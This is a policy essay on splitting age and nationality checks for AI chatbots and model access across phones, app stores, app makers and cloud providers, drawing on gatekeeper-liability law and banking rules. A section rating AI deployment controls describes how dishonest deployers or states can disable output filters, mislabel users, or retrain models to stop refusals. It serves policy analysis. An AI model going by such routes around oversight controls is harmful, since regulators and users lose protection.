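Leaving app stores out also has a drawback, because an age signal protects a child only if the app acts on it. An operator running a companion app from abroad may ignore both the signal and the fine. A store can refuse to carry such an app, which an operating system can't do if it only sends signals. Apple or Google might remove the app under their own rules, but the Institute's plan wouldn't require them to.

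App makers who remain responsible may also hesitate to rely on an age that nobody has checked. If the law punishes a chatbot company whenever the phone reports the wrong age, the company will run its own check too, and families will have to complete both. California avoids this by excusing companies that act in good faith, but this leaves false ages unpunished. The Institute would reduce the burden by limiting the duty to large or especially risky services. That is sensible for most apps, though a small companion app can be risky too.

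### Where the signal doesn't reach

The largest gap is the web browser. EFF reported in May that an earlier draft of California's amendments would have made all web browsers and websites request and collect users' ages, but legislators removed that requirement during the summer. The final text covers an app maker's own website when somebody creates an account or logs in from a device that has the app, so an AI companion site with no app gets no age signal.

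On computers, California's law will require Windows and macOS to ask for the user's age, but it exempts operating systems whose licences let anyone copy, modify and redistribute them, as most versions of Linux do. Volunteers maintain many of these systems, which have no user accounts or legal department, so the exemption is reasonable. CyberInsider notes that it is unclear whether the exemption covers SteamOS, a gaming system that combines open-source and proprietary parts.

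Android phones and most computers also accept software from outside app stores. California counts a website as an app store if it distributes other companies' apps, but apparently not if it offers only its owner's apps. A program that runs an open-weight chatbot on a laptop could therefore reach a child without any request for an age signal.

On a shared device, the age signal reflects the primary user, so a girl using her father's tablet counts as an adult. California's law doesn't hold companies liable for this error, which is fair to them but leaves the child unprotected.

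A false age also spreads to every app that uses the signal. Suppose ten apps each run their own check, each check wrongly passes 20% of children, and the errors are independent. On average, a child gets into two of the ten. If all ten apps instead rely on one signal that wrongly passes 20% of children, the average is still two, but one child in five gets into all ten and the others get into none.

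Whether a single age check shared by all apps is riskier than separate checks in each app depends on what the child wants. A child whom the shared check wrongly records as an adult is unprotected in every app that relies on it. But separate checks give more chances to a child who would be happy with any companion app. If each check wrongly passes 20% of children, and the errors are independent, that child has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten separate checks, compared with 20% for the shared one. The real figures would differ, because a child whose face passes one check will often pass the next. Apple and Google appear to have published nothing on how often the ages they store are wrong.

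California's law also forbids companies from prompting users to change their age. This should prevent a repeat of what happened in Australia, where platforms invited under-16s to prove that they were older. But read literally, the law also stops an app from asking a user to correct an adult age that it suspects is false.

### Why phones can't settle nationality or ownership

Phones are a good place to record age because a parent often sets up a child's phone, knows the child's age and wants the protection. To record nationality, the company would usually have to ask the user, the person the rule might exclude.

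A phone holds some clues to its owner's nationality, such as the country of the app store account, but a French student in Boston may well have a US account. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign persons in June, Apple and Google could not have used such records to sort Anthropic's users by nationality. A phone can also carry a digital credential made from a passport, but the phone only stores the nationality that the issuing government has established.

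Corporate customers mostly bypass this layer. A company that uses a model through an API sends its requests from a server, where nobody has entered a birth date and no app store is involved. An employee's work phone may be registered to the employer, and that registration can identify the company but not its owners.

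## Dividing a duty between layers

A passport credential on a phone splits a nationality check between three parties. The issuing government establishes the holder's nationality, the phone passes it on, and the model developer decides whether to open an account. If the developer admits someone it should have refused, the error may have occurred at any of the three steps. A law that divides the work therefore also has to specify who is responsible for the result.

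### Who answers for a wrong signal

Suppose the companion app receives an adult age signal from the 15-year-old's phone and starts a romantic role-play with her. Somebody may have entered a false birth date, the operating system may have sent the wrong age bracket, or the phone may be using her father's account. If the signal had correctly identified her as a minor and the app had ignored it, only the app maker would be at fault.

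If app makers are liable whenever a user's age is wrong, they will run their own checks, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing one. California and Utah avoid this by protecting app makers that rely on an age signal in good faith, but in California this leaves no company liable for a false birth date. The law could instead make companies that assess age, such as Apple and Google, liable for the quality of their methods, since they can improve those methods and app makers can't. But if Apple and Google had to pay for every false age, they would probably ask all users for ID.

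A company usually loses good-faith protection once it knows that a signal is wrong, which gives it a reason to avoid finding out. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes two American defamation cases that created the same incentive. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe because it had no reason to know what was in a newsletter on its system. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened its users' messages. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less, and Congress overrode the decision the following year. Utah's app store law also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. A better rule would protect an app maker that runs its own check and acts reasonably on the result, and would treat one that disregards obvious evidence as if it knew the signal was wrong.

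### How banks rely on each other's checks

Banks have shared customer checks for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering, and CFATF's *Recommendation 17*, its Caribbean counterpart's text of one of them, covers reliance on another firm. Suppose a customer of Bank A wants an account at Bank B, and B would like to use A's checks:

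1. B can rely on A to verify the customer's identity, identify the beneficial owners and find out what the account is for.
2. B must get this information from A immediately.
3. B must satisfy itself that A will supply copies of the documents on request, and that a regulator supervises A.
4. B remains responsible if the check was inadequate.

The arrangement works because A usually has an existing relationship with the customer, as guidance on Better Regulation explains. It doesn't cover what happens next. Under German law, according to PayTechLaw's *Section 17 AMLA*, a firm cannot hand over the continuous monitoring of its customers to anyone it relies on. Britain's 2007 rules, in *Part 2 Customer Due Diligence*, also required the other firm to consent. That matters because a firm that never agreed to vouch for a customer may not have kept the records. (Britain replaced those rules in 2017.)

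American rules are more lenient towards a bank that relies on another institution's checks. The bank must show that its reliance was reasonable, and the other institution must be federally regulated and certify every year that it runs an anti-money-laundering programme. When regulators issued the rule in 2003, they said that a bank meeting these conditions would not be responsible for the other institution's failure. This resembles the protection for app makers in California and Utah, except that a regulator already supervises the institution that did the checking.

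Reliance differs from outsourcing, in which a contractor carries out the check for the firm, as Persona does for Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that accepted a reseller's word about its customers would be relying on a third party. Under the banking model, the developer would receive each customer's name, owners and purpose at the start, could request the documents later, and would monitor the traffic itself. Unlike in banking, however, no regulator supervises the reseller.

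The model fits age signals less well. Bank B can inspect the evidence behind A's answer, but a well-designed age signal gives the app maker only a result, such as "over 18", and withholds the evidence to protect the user's privacy. A regulator would instead have to test the assessor's method in advance and publish its error rates, so that app makers knew how reliable the signal was.

Ansari considers bank regulation the closest existing model for governing deployed AI, but notes that it took thirty years to build across more than 200 jurisdictions. Its international bodies review countries' rules and exchange reports of suspicious transactions. Without similar bodies for AI, a customer turned away by AI companies in one country can go to companies in another.

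### When to make a gatekeeper liable

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked a more basic question: when should the law punish someone for failing to prevent another person's misconduct? The article's examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain lists Kraakman's four criteria, which in plainer words are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
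2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman's requirements of reliable prevention and affordable detection largely overlap with contact, knowledge, control and the absence of an easy detour. Kraakman also asks whether the law needs a gatekeeper at all. It does for chip smuggling, because many smugglers are beyond the reach of American courts and a vendor earns money on every sale it doesn't question. The June order to Anthropic met the requirement of reliable prevention better than that of affordable detection, because the company could cut off access but couldn't detect nationality at reasonable cost.

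Kraakman's gatekeeper is neither the main wrongdoer nor the main beneficiary of the misconduct. A phone maker or app store fits that description, but the maker of a companion app does not, because its own product carries on the role-play and it earns money from the girl's attention. Holding the app maker responsible is therefore ordinary liability for its own conduct, which needs less justification than holding Apple responsible for another company's chatbot.

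Kraakman also distinguished three roles, which suit different layers. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct, as a cloud provider would under a duty to report large training runs. A bouncer refuses people on simple grounds, as an app store does when it blocks a download. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with people and can monitor and influence their behaviour, as the company behind a chatbot can. A law that made an app store responsible for what a chatbot writes, for example, would give a bouncer a chaperone's duties, because the store would have to supervise conversations it does not see.

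*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes well-known weaknesses of gatekeeper liability in business law. Gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. A small cloud company with one large Chinese customer has both problems.

Liability can also make gatekeepers too strict. CDT (2012), from a digital rights group, warns that the threat of liability leads online intermediaries to block lawful material. For example, suppose a company expects to pay $2,500 for each child it wrongly admits, the maximum for a negligent violation of California's age-signal law, and earns $240 a year from each adult. Over one year, it would gain by turning away ten adults to keep out one child. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises Kraakman's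 model for treating people who seek access as possible wrongdoers and neglecting their rights to privacy and free expression. A penalty for wrongful refusals, or at least a duty to hear appeals quickly, would partly answer that criticism.

Finally, a gatekeeper can disappear. When file-sharing software stopped depending on central services, Zittrain expected governments to ask its developers for programs that someone could alter or recall after installation. Open-weight models create similar pressure on model developers and chip makers.

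### How many people get through two checks

The main attraction of several layers is that a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. A simple model shows when that happens. If an ineligible user has to pass two checks, the share who get through is:

share passing both = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second among those the first missed

If two companies run independent checks that each miss 20% of the users they should block, the second check also misses 20% of those who got past the first, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. But if the second company only reads the first company's signal, it repeats the first company's mistakes, and 20% get through.

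Some users will avoid both checks. If a share *d* moves to an unchecked route, and everyone on that route gets in, total leakage is:

leakage = (1 − *d*) × share passing both + *d*

If 15% of 1,000 ineligible users move to an unchecked route, those 150 all get in. The first check misses 170 of the other 850, and an independent second check misses 34 of those 170. In total, 184 users get in, or 18.4%.

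| Arrangement | Leakage with no unchecked route | Leakage if 15% use one |
|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Two checks, the second reusing the first's signal | 20% | 32% |
| Two checks, the second catching half of those the first missed | 10% | 23.5% |
| Two independent checks that each miss 20% | 4% | 18.4% |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements. They are based on three assumptions: every ineligible user makes one attempt, a user on the checked route must pass both checks, and adding a check doesn't drive more people away.

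In practice, checks are seldom fully independent. A passport check at the phone's set-up and a facial age estimate in the app use different evidence, so a false passport won't help a child pass the age estimate. But an older brother can defeat both by completing them for his sister. And a child who passes one facial age estimate will often pass another.

With two checks, leakage depends more on how many ineligible users take the unchecked route than on the checks' accuracy. Halving both miss rates to 10% would reduce leakage only from 18.4% to about 15.9%, while halving the share who take the unchecked route would reduce it to 11.2%. Adding a second check would increase leakage if the annoyance raised that share from 15% to more than about 29%.

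Requiring two checks also turns away more eligible users. If each check wrongly refuses 5% of adults, independently of the other, requiring both refuses 9.75%. A service can refuse fewer adults by accepting anyone who passes either check, but two checks that each miss 20% of children would then let through 36% of them.

### Dishonest companies and capable states

So far the companies in the model do their jobs honestly and only the users cheat. Ansari drops that assumption and rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use against four kinds of adversary, each with low, medium or high capability. The adversary may be the model's developer, a deployer that runs it for others, a user, or a fine-tuner who retrains it. A control counts as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable in each of the twelve combinations. The number of adequate controls falls steeply with the adversary's capability:

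| Capability of the adversary | Controls adequate against a user | Controls adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | None |

Filters on a model's answers and similar everyday controls work reasonably well against a user with few resources, because vendors designed them for such users. A deployer is harder to control because it often operates the controls itself. A dishonest app maker can label every user an adult, and one that hosts the model on its own servers can switch off the filter. Seventeen of the twenty controls are inadequate against a state-level deployer, and the other three are only partly effective.

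Authenticated account identity, the control closest to a user check, is adequate in only two of the twelve combinations, partial in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in the rest. Cryptographic signatures on a model's intermediate steps have the best ratings, with five adequate and none inadequate. A deployer can't forge these signatures without the vendor's signing keys. But they contain no information about the user, so similar protection for age or nationality checks would require signed attribute tokens tied to the user's device.

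The other two measures with partial ratings against a state are rate limits and secure hardware areas that can prove which software they are running. Ansari gives rate limits a partial rating because a deployer that wants commercial scale still has to go through a platform. That is doubtful for a state with enough chips of its own.

Retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, but it doesn't remove controls outside the model, such as a separate filter, account limits or the platform's power to suspend a customer. So a cloud platform's identity check can still work after a customer retrains the model, as long as the model stays on that platform.

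The ratings are judgements, and they are generous where vendors offer different versions of a control. Ansari generally rates the strongest version because a regulator could require it, but until one does, an adversary can choose the vendor with the weakest.

### When hardware controls and controls on use can replace each other

If a dishonest deployer can defeat most controls on use, a government might prefer to check whoever buys or rents the chips. Ansari compares twenty controls on use with twenty on hardware to see when one kind can replace the other. Nine controls on use have a hardware counterpart that does a similar job. For example, limiting an account's requests corresponds to slowing down a chip remotely. Three others depend on hardware controls. For instance, outsiders can't confirm a cloud platform's promise to run a model only in Germany unless they can verify where the chips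 are. Seven, including filters on answers, have no counterpart. The last, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, has a counterpart for training that relies on different techniques.

Even the nine similar pairs are interchangeable only under two conditions. The activity the rule targets must happen mainly at the stage where the check takes place, and there must be a limit on how far a company can make up for less computing power in training by using more when the model runs, for instance by having it attempt each problem many times.

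Suppose a law requires identity checks only for training runs above 10^25 operations. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations has to identify itself. Another company that uses 10^24 does not, even if it gets similar results by letting its model work much longer on each question. Ansari gives 10^26 and 10^24 as a possible trade-off, not a measured one. A rule that covered only use would have the opposite gap, because a company could do more of the computation in training. As this trade-off becomes easier, controls on the hardware itself, such as verified chip location, become more important, since both training and use need chips.

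Ansari pairs account identity for model users with know-your-customer checks for renters of computing power. The procedures are similar, but a cloud provider's check identifies the model developer, not the developer's customers. One check can therefore replace the other only when the same organisation rents the chips and uses the model, as when a Chinese laboratory trains a model for itself. AI vendors already tie requests to accounts, whereas Ansari, in an earlier hardware study, rates customer checks for computing power as "near-term", partly because providers would have to coordinate.

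### One check or several

The best argument for a single check is that everyone knows who is responsible. If a regulator finds children using an adult service, it can go to one company, test its method and order a repair. A single check is also cheaper. At the British median price of 6 pence per check, checking 30 million people once would cost £1.8 million, while checking them separately for ten apps would cost £18 million. A single check also spares users from sending the same passport to ten companies, each of which could lose it.

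Dividing a duty between layers makes it easier to shift blame. An app maker can say that it trusted the phone, the phone maker that it trusted the parent, and the model developer that its contract banned minors. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an earlier article by Tuch, points out that writers on gatekeeper liability had generally assumed a single gatekeeper, although several usually act on the same business deal and depend on one another. Each may be less careful because the others are there. In the leakage model, two careless companies whose independent checks each miss 45% would together let through about 20%, no better than one careful company.

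The strongest argument for dividing the duty between layers is that no single company can be trusted with all of it. A dishonest deployer will sabotage its own check, and only someone outside the company can notice. Honest companies also make mistakes that another layer can catch. For instance, when Google's cloud customers send images to Anthropic's models, Google runs its own classifier for suspected child abuse images, in addition to Anthropic's filters. AVPA, the trade association for age-check vendors, argues that signals from devices and app stores complement a service's own duties, and suggests reusing proofs of age for lower-risk purposes. AVPA's members would sell more checks under this approach, but the argument also fits the leakage figures, because a second check is more useful where a miss does more harm.

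A single check also gives the companies that run it a great deal of power. If only Apple and Google could certify age, every app would depend on their terms, and a user with a wrong result couldn't get checked elsewhere. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo warns that firms which enforce rules on the government's behalf can acquire "unaccountable authority". Dividing the duty between layers doesn't remove this danger. Ansari notes that Google's cloud customers can't configure or appeal against the safeguards that Google adds to another developer's model. Separate duties at each layer also burden small companies most, since they have to connect to every system and answer to every partner. Even a requirement as simple as filtering answers works differently at each of the four AI vendors that Ansari studied. Amazon sells the filter as a product that the customer configures, while OpenAI provides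 it as a free service that the customer has to call separately.

The two designs conflict most directly over privacy. A reused signal requires no new data but repeats the first check's errors. An independent check catches some of those errors but needs different evidence, so users may have to hand over more data, such as a face scan on top of a passport.

This conflict is smaller when the second layer uses evidence it already has instead of collecting another document. A chatbot company can compare the phone's age bracket with what the user writes about school, and a cloud provider can compare a customer's ownership papers with how that customer uses the service. The law could then give one company the main duty and full liability, and make the others answer only for their own part, such as sending an accurate signal or not ignoring evidence in their own records.

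Companies will still hesitate to report a wrong signal if the report exposes them to a fine. Ansari suggests borrowing from aviation, where independent bodies investigate accidents and reporting is separate from liability. An app maker that discovered a thousand children with adult age signals could then tell an investigator at once, without first asking its lawyers about the legal risk.
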